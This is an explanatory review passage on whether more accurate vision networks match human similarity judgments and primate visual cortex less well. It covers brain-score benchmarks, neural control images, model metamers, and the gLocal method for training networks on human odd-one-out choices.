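To classify a photograph, each network computes the dot product of the photograph's vector with each of the four vectors in its column. For the dog, network A gets 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf", −3 for "canoe" and −5 for "truck". The softmax function turns these scores into a probability of 0.88 for the correct label. Network B gets the same scores with "wolf" and "canoe" swapped, so the probability of "dog" is again 0.88. Both networks also give the correct label a probability of 0.88 for each of the other three photographs.

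Networks A and B classify equally well, but they differ in which of dog, wolf and canoe is the odd one out. It is the canoe in network A, where the dog and the wolf are the closest pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the wolf in network B, where the dog and the canoe are the closest pair. Ordinary training on labels doesn't favor A, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label.

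Further training can make A's similarities less like people's. If its vectors keep their length but move to the corners of a square, such as (1.58, 1.58) for the dog and (1.58, −1.58) for the wolf, the probability of the correct label rises from 0.88 to 0.99. But moving the dog and wolf apart in this way makes the dog as similar to the canoe as to the wolf, even though people would group the two animals together. Label smoothing, which treats all the wrong labels alike, also encourages this kind of separation, and this may be why it lowered odd-one-out accuracy.

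Real networks have less freedom, because dogs and wolves share visible features. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* introduces *Levels*, a dataset that shows how much freedom remains. It contains odd-one-out choices by 473 people on three kinds of picture triplet. Coarse triplets have pictures from three very different categories, fine triplets have three from the same category, and class-boundary triplets have two from one category and one from another.

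Five people judged each triplet, and a network's answer counts as correct if it matches the most common human answer. The last row of the table shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A network could score higher than this, because a majority answer is less noisy than one person's.

| Model | Training | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
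| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | ImageNet without labels | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | More photographs, no labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| CapPa ViT-B | Writing captions | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Matching captions | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| SigLIP So400m | Matching captions | 50.2% | 57.3% | 90.4% |
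| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Text and images | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text and images | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| People | | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer trained on labels, was close to chance (33.3%) on coarse triplets but close to human agreement at class boundaries. ViT-L, the largest of the three label-trained transformers, was the best network at class boundaries and the worst on the other two kinds of triplet. ViT-B placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits, apparently because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

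DINOv1 has the same architecture as ViT-B and was trained on the same photographs but without labels. It scored 16 points higher on coarse triplets. This suggests that the labels account for most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the two networks' training also differed in other details.

ViT-B's similarities also matched the ratings collected by Peterson and colleagues poorly on a measure that ignores vector length, with a correlation of 0.09 for photographs from mixed categories and an average of 0.23 within single categories such as animals or furniture. Vector length therefore does not explain ViT-B's result, even though the scores above use dot products, which depend on length as well as direction. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found that vision models generally match people less well on coarse similarity than on similarity in visual detail.

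The networks' uncertainty also matches human difficulty less well on coarse triplets. People take longer over difficult triplets, and their response times correlated with the networks' uncertainty at 0.21 to 0.43 on class-boundary triplets, but only −0.01 to 0.18 on coarse ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model from 2025, agreed with the majority of people on coarse triplets about as often as a single person did. A system can therefore be highly capable and still give human-like answers about distant categories. But Gemini answered in words, so its score does not show how its internal representations are arranged.

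The number of classes matters too. Mehta and Bonner found an advantage for eight broad classes over 1,000 narrow ones in all ten object groups they examined. The advantage was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing.

The *Levels* results for EcoSet fit this pattern better than the study that reports them suggests. The study attributes EcoSet's poor results to its having only 565 classes, fewer than ImageNet. On coarse triplets, however, three of four architectures scored higher when trained on EcoSet than on ImageNet. Inception v3, for example, scored 45.9% with EcoSet and 36.1% with ImageNet. At class boundaries, three of the four scored higher with ImageNet training. ResNet-50 scored 91.9% with ImageNet and 63.9% with EcoSet. All the pictures in *Levels* come from ImageNet, which probably contributed to that advantage.

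Networks also learn broad categories early in training. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) compared the similarities networks learn between categories with how closely those categories are related in meaning. Most of the improvement in this match came within about 25 epochs, while the largest gains in accuracy continued for 50 to 100. One convolutional network separated animals from artefacts after only five epochs. Much of the later gain in accuracy therefore did not come from arranging broad categories better.

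Narrow classes do not fully explain the decline in perceptual similarity. Kumar and colleagues trained ResNets on random selections of 50 to 900 ImageNet classes. With fewer classes, the six-layer network's lead over the 200-layer network shrank but did not disappear.

### Cues that people do not use

A network can improve its ImageNet accuracy by using any cue that predicts the label, whether or not people would use it. If most photographs of canoes show water, for example, water helps to identify canoes. In ClickMe, people mostly marked parts of the object itself, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps gave more weight to the surroundings. Linsley and colleagues cite backgrounds and watermarks as examples of cues that vision transformers rely on.

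The recordings from IT support the same conclusion. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces. In some of the most accurate networks, including a 152-layer ResNet, the units that best matched these neurons responded strongly to backgrounds instead. In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, networks with more training data, self-supervised networks and adversarially trained networks had the same problem.

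Changing the cues that networks rely on gives better evidence that these cues matter. The researchers used a method called harmonization to train networks to rely on the regions people had marked, and these networks predicted the IT neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks. The other networks' poorer predictions were therefore probably not due to their architectures alone.

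The maps are a rough measure. People tend to mark the middle of a photograph, and only 42 of the 84 networks matched individual ClickMe maps better than the average of all the maps did. A network's map shows how sensitive the network is to tiny changes in single pixels, which may differ from what it relies on when whole regions disappear. The timed experiment with hidden pixels helps because it tests recognition directly.

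Superhuman accuracy cannot explain most of the decline. A network that is more accurate than people must correctly classify some photographs that people get wrong, and may need to use different cues from people to do so. But only four of the TIMM networks were more accurate than people, and the predictions began to get worse below human accuracy.

It is less clear that unusual cues explain the results on distorted patches. An accurate classifier has to ignore blur and noise, so it might lose the ability to tell how severe they are. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring how much farther the more distorted patch lay from the original than the less distorted one. As a 200-layer ResNet trained, this difference stayed fairly constant while the perceptual score fell. Low-scoring networks also did not depend more on fine detail. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the cause remains unclear.

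### Measures that reward different things

Error-pattern agreement can improve with accuracy simply because an inaccurate network makes too many mistakes to match people's. Suppose people label 90 of 100 photographs correctly. If a network labels only 50 correctly, it can agree with people on at most 60, even if it fails on all ten that people get wrong. Error consistency corrects this agreement for chance:

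κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two systems with these accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. The highest possible values are:

| Network's accuracy | Highest agreement | Expected agreement | Highest κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 100% | 82% | 1.00 |
| 98% | 92% | 88.4% | 0.31 |

Going from 50% to 90% accuracy raises the limit fivefold, regardless of which objects the network represents as similar. Beyond human accuracy, the limit falls because the network makes too few mistakes to match the human ones. Brain-Score's behavioural benchmark uses a correlation, so these limits do not apply to it exactly, but a network that cannot recognise the objects also scores badly on it. This effect of accuracy helps explain how error-pattern agreement could keep rising in Gokce and Schrimpf's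 experiments while neural predictivity levelled off.

Accurate classification does not directly help a network match human odd-one-out choices, because class labels do not determine a correct answer for most triplets. Neural predictivity differs from both classification accuracy and odd-one-out agreement, because the regression used to predict brain activity can reweight the network's features.

The measures also rank existing networks differently. Across 42 networks scored on every measure, *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* found that odd-one-out accuracy was more closely related to prediction of V1 activity than to prediction of IT activity or to other behavioural scores. Agreement with ClickMe maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure. But with so few networks and a strict threshold, a correlation had to be around 0.5 to be significant, so weaker relationships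 could exist. The top two networks in Brain-Score's overall ranking were only 71st and 75th in neural predictivity.

A more accurate network can make more human-like mistakes, be no better at matching human odd-one-out choices, and predict activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well than an older network. It is therefore misleading to describe the gap as a single loss of human-likeness.

### Is the decline real?

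There is good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy no longer improves predictions of IT, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse. Some published examples show only a lack of improvement. For instance, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted IT about as well as a ResNet with 84.9%.

The studies may also exaggerate the trend by emphasising the Pareto frontier, the curve through the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and neural predictivity. Strictly defined, this frontier contains only networks that no other network beats on both scores, so it always slopes down, even if the scores are unrelated. The trend across all networks is better evidence, and so are experiments that change one factor at a time, as Kumar and colleagues did. The case for a real decline is therefore stronger for perceptual similarity than for IT.

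All the TIMM networks were trained on ImageNet labels, even those that first learned from captions or unlabelled photographs. This final fine-tuning could have made their representations less brain-like. Scoring the same networks before and after fine-tuning would test this. Fine-tuning is unlikely to explain everything, because Kumar and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet from the start and still saw perceptual scores fall. It also cannot explain the weak coarse similarity of SigLIP and CapPa in *Levels*, since the table shows them without ImageNet fine-tuning.

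Researchers probably didn't overlook a human-like layer in the more accurate networks. Both IT analyses used the best layer of each network, which if anything favours deep networks because they have more layers to choose from. Kumar and colleagues also compared the best single layers of their ResNets, and the deeper networks still did worse.

A poor method of comparison could miss useful features in accurate networks. When Kumar and colleagues fitted a linear layer to human judgments, the six-layer ResNet's lead over the 200-layer one shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8, so about half of the gap came from how the networks weighted their features. The IT studies already fit a regression, so simple reweighting cannot remove the decline there. But the second set of recordings used only 14 photographs per monkey, so its regression may not have found the best weights, especially for networks with many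 units. This is a less likely explanation for the first decline, because Brain-Score used a larger set of pictures.

Studies in which larger networks match the brain slightly better do not contradict these results, because size and accuracy are different variables. Raugel and colleagues varied the size of DINOv3 but kept the training pictures the same, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared networks that differed in many ways at once. The two studies also used different recordings. Among Linsley's more accurate networks, none of the number of parameters, number of layers, architecture or training data explained the differences in IT predictions, so size alone does not seem to cause the decline in IT.

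*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that vision and language models with better benchmark results also match the brain better, and interprets this as a kind of convergent evolution. But even when the correlation across many networks is positive, the match to the brain can level off or decline among the best ones. In early Brain-Score results, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and how well networks predicted IT activity was 0.92 overall, but weaker among the most accurate networks of the time.

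## Does a high brain score show that a network works as the brain does?

Vision networks with very different architectures and training objectives predict activity in visual cortex about equally well. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of such networks had correlations with high-level visual cortex within 0.1 of one another. These networks can't all work as the brain does, so a high score alone doesn't show that a network does.

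*Only Brains Align with Brains* found similar ties among 47 networks, using fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. In most brain regions, several networks counted as tied with the best one. V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores, but the leading group also included two versions of CLIP, which learned from captions, and the VGG Transformer, which learned to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

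The study treats a network as tied with the top-scoring network if its average score lies within the 95% confidence interval of the top network's average. This rule may exaggerate the number of ties, because the interval reflects how much the ten people differ, and a person with noisy scans lowers every network's score. Comparing two networks person by person would be more sensitive. Even so, the differences in score are small for networks that have so little else in common.

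When the comparison used regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did in almost every region. This comparison gives the networks an advantage, because another person's scans contain noise and a network's responses do not. Scores this high also leave little room for a better network to score higher. Scores from representational similarity analysis (RSA) showed no such limit.

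### Why a flexible fit can hide differences

An encoding model can give weight to any units that happen to rise and fall with a neuron's activity, even if they respond to something else. Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a face. Network A has a unit for face outlines, while network B has only a unit for fur:

| | Dog's face | Cat's face | Canoe | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
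| Outline unit in network A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur unit in network B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks predict the neuron perfectly. Testing them on new photographs won't tell them apart if faces and fur also appear together in those. Pictures of a fur coat or a bald man would, but an ordinary test set may contain few such pictures.

The neuroscientist Tatiana Engel found a similar problem when she compared models with the systems that had generated their data. According to Nautilus' *AI is helping scientists explain the brain*, the models that predicted the data best were sometimes the furthest from those systems' core features.

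### The case for controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and others built a broader objection on this point in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Most benchmarks measure how well a network predicts responses to a fixed set of pictures. They don't vary the pictures' features one at a time, so a good score doesn't show which features produced it. Psychologists instead design experiments to test one hypothesis, for example by giving an object the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. Bowers and others argued that networks do poorly on many such experiments. For instance, people rely mainly on shape, while many networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture. They concluded that researchers had overstated how well networks explain human vision.

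*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2023 with many replies. Tal Golan and others replied that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed experiment counts against one network, and researchers can respond by building another. James DiCarlo and others emphasised that a model of vision has to accept pictures as input, which many psychological theories cannot do. They proposed turning the psychologists' experiments into shared benchmarks for testing every model.

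Bowers and others agreed in their response that networks will be important in modelling vision, but maintained that many claims that networks resemble people were unjustified. This is a strong objection to treating an existing brain score as evidence of a shared mechanism, but a weaker one to neural networks in general, because an experiment that exposes one network's faults may also identify a better network.

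### Predicting the network from the brain

One way to make the test harder is to reverse the regression. Muzellec and Kar (2026), whose work Mineault describes, predicted the responses of network units from neural recordings. These predictions were less accurate than the usual forward predictions of neural responses from network units, and the researchers could not recover a counterpart for many units from the neurons. Features that the brain area lacks lower a network's reverse score but not its forward score.

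Some of this asymmetry could come from the recordings. Electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), so a network unit may be unpredictable because the matching neurons weren't recorded. Neurons' responses are also noisy, which makes them worse predictors than network units. Neither problem easily explains Muzellec and Kar's other finding that adversarially trained networks have higher reverse predictivity, because the recordings are equally sparse and noisy for every network. Mineault interprets this finding to mean that ordinary networks learn many brittle features, which help with the training pictures but can fail when a picture changes slightly.

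Mineault also compares how brains and networks spread their activity over dimensions. Carsen Stringer and others (2019) recorded mouse V1 and ranked the dimensions of its activity by variance. The variance of the nth dimension was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth had about a tenth of the variance of the first. If the variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in a picture could change the response abruptly, and if it fell faster, the area could represent fewer differences between pictures. Nathan Kong and others (2022) found a similar pattern in macaque V1, and more robust networks matched it better.

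### Using other brains as the standard

*Only Brains Align with Brains* adds a requirement to the usual comparison. A network layer that resembles a brain region should also relate to the other regions as that region does. To test this, the researchers take one person's activity in a region such as V4 and measure how well it matches each visual region in a second person. These scores form the region's alignment pattern. They then compute the same pattern for a network layer and correlate the two.

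Here is an invented example with three regions. MT is an area that responds to motion:

| | V1 | V4 | MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Layer from network A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Layer from network B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both layers score 0.40 on V4, so they would rank equally on a standard benchmark. But network A's pattern of scores across brain areas has a correlation of 1 with the human pattern, while network B's has a correlation of 0. Network B's layer matches MT far too well and V1 too poorly to be a good model of V4.

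The human patterns were very similar from person to person, so individual differences can't explain why even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks that had tied on the usual score differed sharply on this test. The test does require more than good prediction of one brain area. A network could in principle contain an excellent model of V4 but have no stage resembling V1, though it would still process pictures differently from the brain.

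*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) examines the response within a single brain region. A region's response to a picture is a list of numbers, one per voxel, and a network may predict some patterns in that list but not others. Two networks can therefore have the same average accuracy while predicting different parts of the response.

The method has three steps:

1. The researchers split the repeated scans of each picture into two halves and predict one half from the other. The directions that they can predict reliably become the reference, each with a weight ω that reflects how reliable it is.
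2. They predict the region's responses from a network, or from another person's brain, and find the set of directions that these predictions cover.
3. They calculate how much of each reference direction lies within that set.

The result for the k most reliable directions is

coverage = Σ ωⱼcⱼ / Σ ωⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the predictions fully contain direction j and 0 if they are at right angles to it. Suppose the first direction has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and a network fully covers the first but only a quarter of the second. Its coverage is 1 for the first direction alone and 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 for both.

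Nakamura and colleagues applied this to eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, who all saw the same 515 photographs several times. In V1 to V4, the first three directions carried an average of 88.6% of the total weight. Predictions from another person's brain covered 0.959 of the first direction and 0.868 of the first ten. People therefore share most of the reliable directions, but somewhat less of the minor ones.

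In some cases, a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture predicted the responses about equally well but covered different directions. This may help explain why random networks predict responses in early visual areas surprisingly well. The analysis stops at V4, so it doesn't show whether the networks that predict IT responses equally well also differ in this way.

### Changing a network without changing its output

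If a network could do a task well with only one internal arrangement, similar performance would be good evidence of similar processing. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) altered a trained network's weights while keeping its outputs nearly fixed, to test how much its internal arrangement could vary.

Two networks can produce the same outputs but differ in how well they match the brain. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two units. If we add 5 to the first unit and subtract 5 from the second for every photograph with snow, all the outputs stay the same. But the snowy photographs now lie far from the others in the space of the two units, so an RSA comparison with the brain could give a quite different result.

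For a large network, Huang and colleagues measure how far the outputs have moved from the original ones:

L = ½ E‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀(x) is the original network's output for input x, f(x) is the altered network's, and E is the average over inputs. For a small change δ in the weights, L is about ½ δᵀHδ. The Hessian H is a table that describes how steeply L rises in each direction. Along a direction where H has an eigenvalue of 200, a step of length 0.1 raises L by ½ × 200 × 0.01 = 1. Along one with an eigenvalue of 0.002, the same step raises it by only 0.00001. Trained networks have a few steep directions and a great many flat ones.

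The method takes a small step along the flat directions, corrects any change in the outputs, then repeats. It recalculates the flat directions whenever the outputs drift too far. The researchers can also steer the steps towards a goal, such as making the internal representations as different as possible from the originals.

They first tried this on small recurrent networks that had to remember three binary values. The original networks stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable states, arranged like the corners of a cube. After an unsteered walk, a network still gave the right answers, but the stable states had disappeared and its activity kept drifting within eight separate regions. All the altered networks were more than 99.9% accurate, although some were more easily disturbed or lost their memories during long waits.

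Applied to vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the method found representations that differed more from the original than those of any independently trained network in the comparison, including networks with different architectures and training objectives.

However, steering is a search for unusual solutions that ordinary training would rarely find. In the memory task, independently trained networks were close to the original, while the steered ones were far from it. Ordinary training seems to produce a narrow set of solutions, which may be one reason why so many networks have similar brain scores. Good performance alone doesn't show whether evolution and development lead to the same set.

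### Images that control neurons

If a model has identified what drives a neuron, researchers should be able to use it to change the neuron's activity. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed in 2019 that images made with a network could push neurons in monkey V4 beyond their usual firing rates. This is good evidence that networks capture more than accidental correlations. Newer experiments use the same idea to compare networks that predict neural activity equally well.

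Prince and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. They recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted encoding models on 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to other photographs about equally well. The researchers then chose the five most reliable recording sites and made new images in three steps:

1. They started from one of ten ordinary photographs.
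2. They used the encoding model to work out which changes to the photograph should raise or lower the site's response.
3. They made a series of 11 versions, from one that should suppress the response to one that should enhance it, and showed them to the monkey the next day.

The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses:

| | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
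| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The adversarially trained network mostly altered the outlines of faces in the images, while the standard one altered local textures such as hair and fur. This may explain the result, because the standard network seems to have predicted the neurons partly from features that accompany faces, much as network B did in the earlier example.

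This was a small pilot, with two networks and five sites in each monkey. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a larger study by the same group, posted in October 2026. For each neuron, the researchers made images meant to produce 11 different firing rates, some far outside the neuron's normal range. Leading networks that had appeared to predict brain activity equally well differed in how precisely they controlled it.

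*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarises three findings from this work. Networks that predicted neurons' activity well did not always control it well. Those that failed to control it tended to change fine detail in the images, which affected the neurons less. Some networks that could not drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other networks would work.

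Their explanation starts from the fact that some features vary much more than others across natural photographs. If the features are uncorrelated, errors in the fitted weights add this much to the squared prediction error:

Σ vᵢ(ŵᵢ − wᵢ)²

where vᵢ is the variance of feature i, wᵢ its true weight and ŵᵢ its fitted weight. Suppose coarse shape has a variance of 100 and fine texture a variance of 0.01. The neuron responds only to shape, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression gives (1, 3). The mistake adds only 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 to the prediction error, while the neuron's responses have a variance of 100. Predicted and actual responses still have a correlation above 0.999.

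To raise the response, the faulty model changes the picture in the direction of its weights, which changes texture three times as much as shape. A step of length 1 changes shape by 0.32 and texture by 0.95. The model predicts a rise of 3.16, but the response rises by only 0.32. If a better model makes a picture that changes only shape, the faulty model predicts the picture's effect correctly, which explains the third finding.

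Such errors are likely because a feature that hardly varies across the photographs provides little information about its weight. Wang and colleagues' theory uses the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the recordings to predict which weights are most prone to error.

The theory also implies that a network with a poor control score may still contain the right feature, and fail only because the regression gave too much weight to a wrong one. In that case, more recordings or a method that keeps the images looking natural might improve its control without any change to the network. Adversarially trained networks may also have a built-in advantage, since they learn to ignore the faint, fine-grained changes that ruin other networks' images. But they also do better on the reverse regression, which makes no new images, so this advantage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

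### Images that models disagree about

Ordinary photographs are an inefficient way to choose between two good models, because the models make mostly the same predictions for them. If two models make the same prediction for 98 of 100 pictures, only the other two pictures can show which model is better. Researchers can therefore search for controversial stimuli, pictures for which the models make different predictions.

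Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2020) made such pictures for networks that recognise handwritten digits and for others trained on small photographs of objects. One network might confidently classify a picture as a 3 and another as a 7. People then judged how likely it was that each digit or object was present. The networks that best matched their judgments had learned what pictures in general look like, rather than only how to assign labels. None of the networks fully explained the human answers.

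Prince and colleagues used the method on neurons, with images that one ResNet-50 predicted would excite a neuron and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. This comparison is fairer than the control test in one respect, since both networks had to predict responses to the same images.

A review by Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte, announced in August in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), connects this approach to optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the measurements expected to be most informative. But the method can only rank the models that researchers include, and no picture will distinguish models by a mistake they all make.

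Model metamers test one network at a time. Jenelle Feather and others (2023) recorded a network layer's response to a photograph, then adjusted a noise image until the layer responded in almost the same way. Later layers also respond nearly identically to the two images, so the network gives them the same label. But people often couldn't recognise the new image at all when it was made to match a late layer. Sounds made in the same way from hearing networks were often unrecognisable too.

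An encoding model based on such a layer has to predict the same brain response to both images, since their representations match. If the brain responds differently to a recognisable dog and to what looks like noise, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them. Testing the model only on ordinary photographs would never reveal this error.

Metamers from one network were often unrecognisable to other networks too, so each network seems to be insensitive to some differences of its own, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still did worse than the networks.

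### Do brain scores predict human perception?

A network's score on standard brain benchmarks had little to do with how recognisable its metamers were to people. If brain scores measured how closely a network's vision resembles ours, networks with higher scores should also match human perception better, and their metamers should be easier to recognise.

de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested the idea with textures. They used 5,640 pictures in 47 classes that people had named with words such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". To describe a texture, they recorded which of a layer's features tend to occur together, wherever they appear in the picture:

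G_ij = Σ F_im F_jm

where F_im is the response of feature i at position m. Suppose one feature detects stripes and responds 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions, and another detects red. If the stripes are red, the second feature also responds 1, 0, 1, 0, and the sum is 2. If the gaps between the stripes are red, it responds 0, 1, 0, 1, and the sum is 0.

The researchers calculated these sums for 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and used an algorithm to sort the pictures into 47 clusters. They then measured how much information a picture's cluster gives about its human class. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits, and the best network reached about 2.7 bits. This measure did not correlate significantly with the networks' Brain-Score results (−0.13 for the overall score, −0.17 for neural predictivity and −0.03 for behaviour).

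These correlations are very imprecise because they come from only 12 networks. The 95% confidence interval for neural predictivity runs from roughly −0.68 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The networks were also trained in much the same way, which limits how much their scores could differ. The classes reflect the words people choose for textures, which may not match how similar the textures look to them. The study shows that a good score for object recognition can't replace a direct test of texture perception, but it is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

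### Does predicting the brain explain it?

The disagreement has become more pressing because several teams are now training large networks directly on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are spending tens of millions of dollars on this, and that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or started building such models in 2026. In a *Journal of Neuroscience* article published on 11 November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation has to include the body.

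Mineault's argument starts from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and others put forward in 2024. It holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same representations, because only one arrangement fits the world they all learn from. If brains had exactly these representations too, neuroscientists could wait for better networks. Mineault thinks they don't, since predictions of IT have stopped improving. But if one should expect convergence, each exception is informative, and "divergence between capable neural networks and brains becomes a central object of study".

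On this view, a network's successes and failures at predicting brain activity both help to explain the brain. A network that predicts most of a region's activity shows what training on ordinary pictures is enough to produce, and the remaining errors point to something particular about brains. Toneva (2026) similarly suggests, in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, that researchers could treat networks as biologists treat fruit flies, altering them to find out what each change does, although nobody built these networks to explain the brain.

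The opposing argument is that an explanation must be shorter than the data it explains. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* calls this compression, which means turning a large dataset into an idea that people can teach and apply elsewhere. For example, a model of how people make decisions began in psychology and later explained why single neurons in the parietal cortex gradually increase their firing. A network that has only learned which outputs go with which inputs could not be extended from behavior to neurons in this way.

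The essay draws on an experiment by Keyon Vafa and others (2025), who trained a transformer to predict the orbits of simulated planets. The transformer predicted the planets' positions accurately. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and different formulas fitted them in different samples of solar systems. The transformer had predicted the orbits without relying on the simple law that produced them, and a brain model with millions of parameters could likewise predict brain activity without working as the brain does.

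A second objection, made in The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, is that the body shapes how the brain functions, so models of the brain should include feedback, the mechanics of the body and the brain's division into specialised modules. But in many of the vision experiments, an animal or person keeps still while pictures flash up on a screen. A network can score perfectly on these experiments without explaining how an animal moves its eyes to see better, or what it needs vision for.

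How much a network's lack of a body matters depends on what the network is meant to explain. The Brain-Score recordings from V4 and IT stop less than a fifth of a second after a picture appears, which leaves hardly any time for a movement to change what the monkey sees. A network without a body might well explain that first response, but it is less likely to explain how people search a room or pick up a cup.

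*Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes separate standards for using a network as a tool and for claiming that it computes as the brain does. A researcher who needs a tool, for instance to choose pictures for an experiment, can rely on ordinary prediction scores. The claim about computation needs further evidence, such as matching patterns across regions. This division is sensible, but a tool also needs to be tested for its intended use, because a network that predicts responses to photographs very well may still be a poor choice for designing images that drive neurons.

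## Can human similarity be trained into a network, and what changes when it is?

Researchers can bring almost any vision network much closer to human similarity judgments by training it on those judgments. Whether the network also becomes more useful depends on how they do it. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used the linear probe to transform networks' vectors to reproduce human odd-one-out choices, then tested whether the transformed vectors made it easier to learn new categories from a few examples. In a five-shot test, a simple classifier learns each class from five labelled photographs and then labels new ones. For one version of CLIP, the transformation raised odd-one-out accuracy from 46.7% to 60.1% but lowered average five-shot accuracy from 67.7% to 47.6%.

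### Keeping the fine distinctions

The damage occurs because the human data include few comparisons between similar objects. The THINGS triplets are random, so most compare very different objects, such as a dog, a canoe and a spoon. Fitting the transformation to them helps separate animals from vehicles but does little to separate breeds of dog.

Suppose one unit separates animals from artefacts and another separates beagles from basset hounds. Fitting the triplets requires a weight of 2 on the first unit, but any weight on the second fits them equally well. The probe's usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 if the second weight is 0 and 8 if it is 2. Minimising the penalty therefore sets the second weight to 0, which gives beagles and basset hounds the same vector. The loss in real networks was nearly as drastic. When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each photograph's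 nearest neighbour among 50,000 ImageNet photographs before and after the transformation, only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same one.

A different penalty avoids much of this. It measures how far the matrix W is from a multiple of the identity matrix, which would stretch all directions equally and leave every cosine similarity unchanged:

‖W − cI‖²

where c is the average of the diagonal entries of W. In the example, the weights 2 and 0 have an average of 1 and a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while the weights 2 and 2 have no penalty at all. The breed information now survives unless the triplets give a reason to remove it. With this penalty, 73.7% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

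The full method, gLocal (for "global-local"), adds a term that protects neighbours directly. For each photograph i, a softmax turns its similarities to all the other photographs into probabilities, p_ij before the transformation and q_ij after it. The local term for n photographs is

L_local = −(1/(n² − n)) Σ p_ij ln q_ij

It becomes large when two photographs that used to be close move apart. The method then chooses W to

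minimise (1 − α) L_triplets + α L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

where L_triplets is the probe's ordinary loss on human choices and α sets the balance between the two aims. This kept the nearest neighbour for 76.3% of the photographs, and it cost almost nothing in agreement with people. The results for the same version of CLIP were:

| | Original | Fitted to triplets only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
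| Five-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

Anomaly detection means picking out photographs that do not belong to a given class, and chance is 50%.

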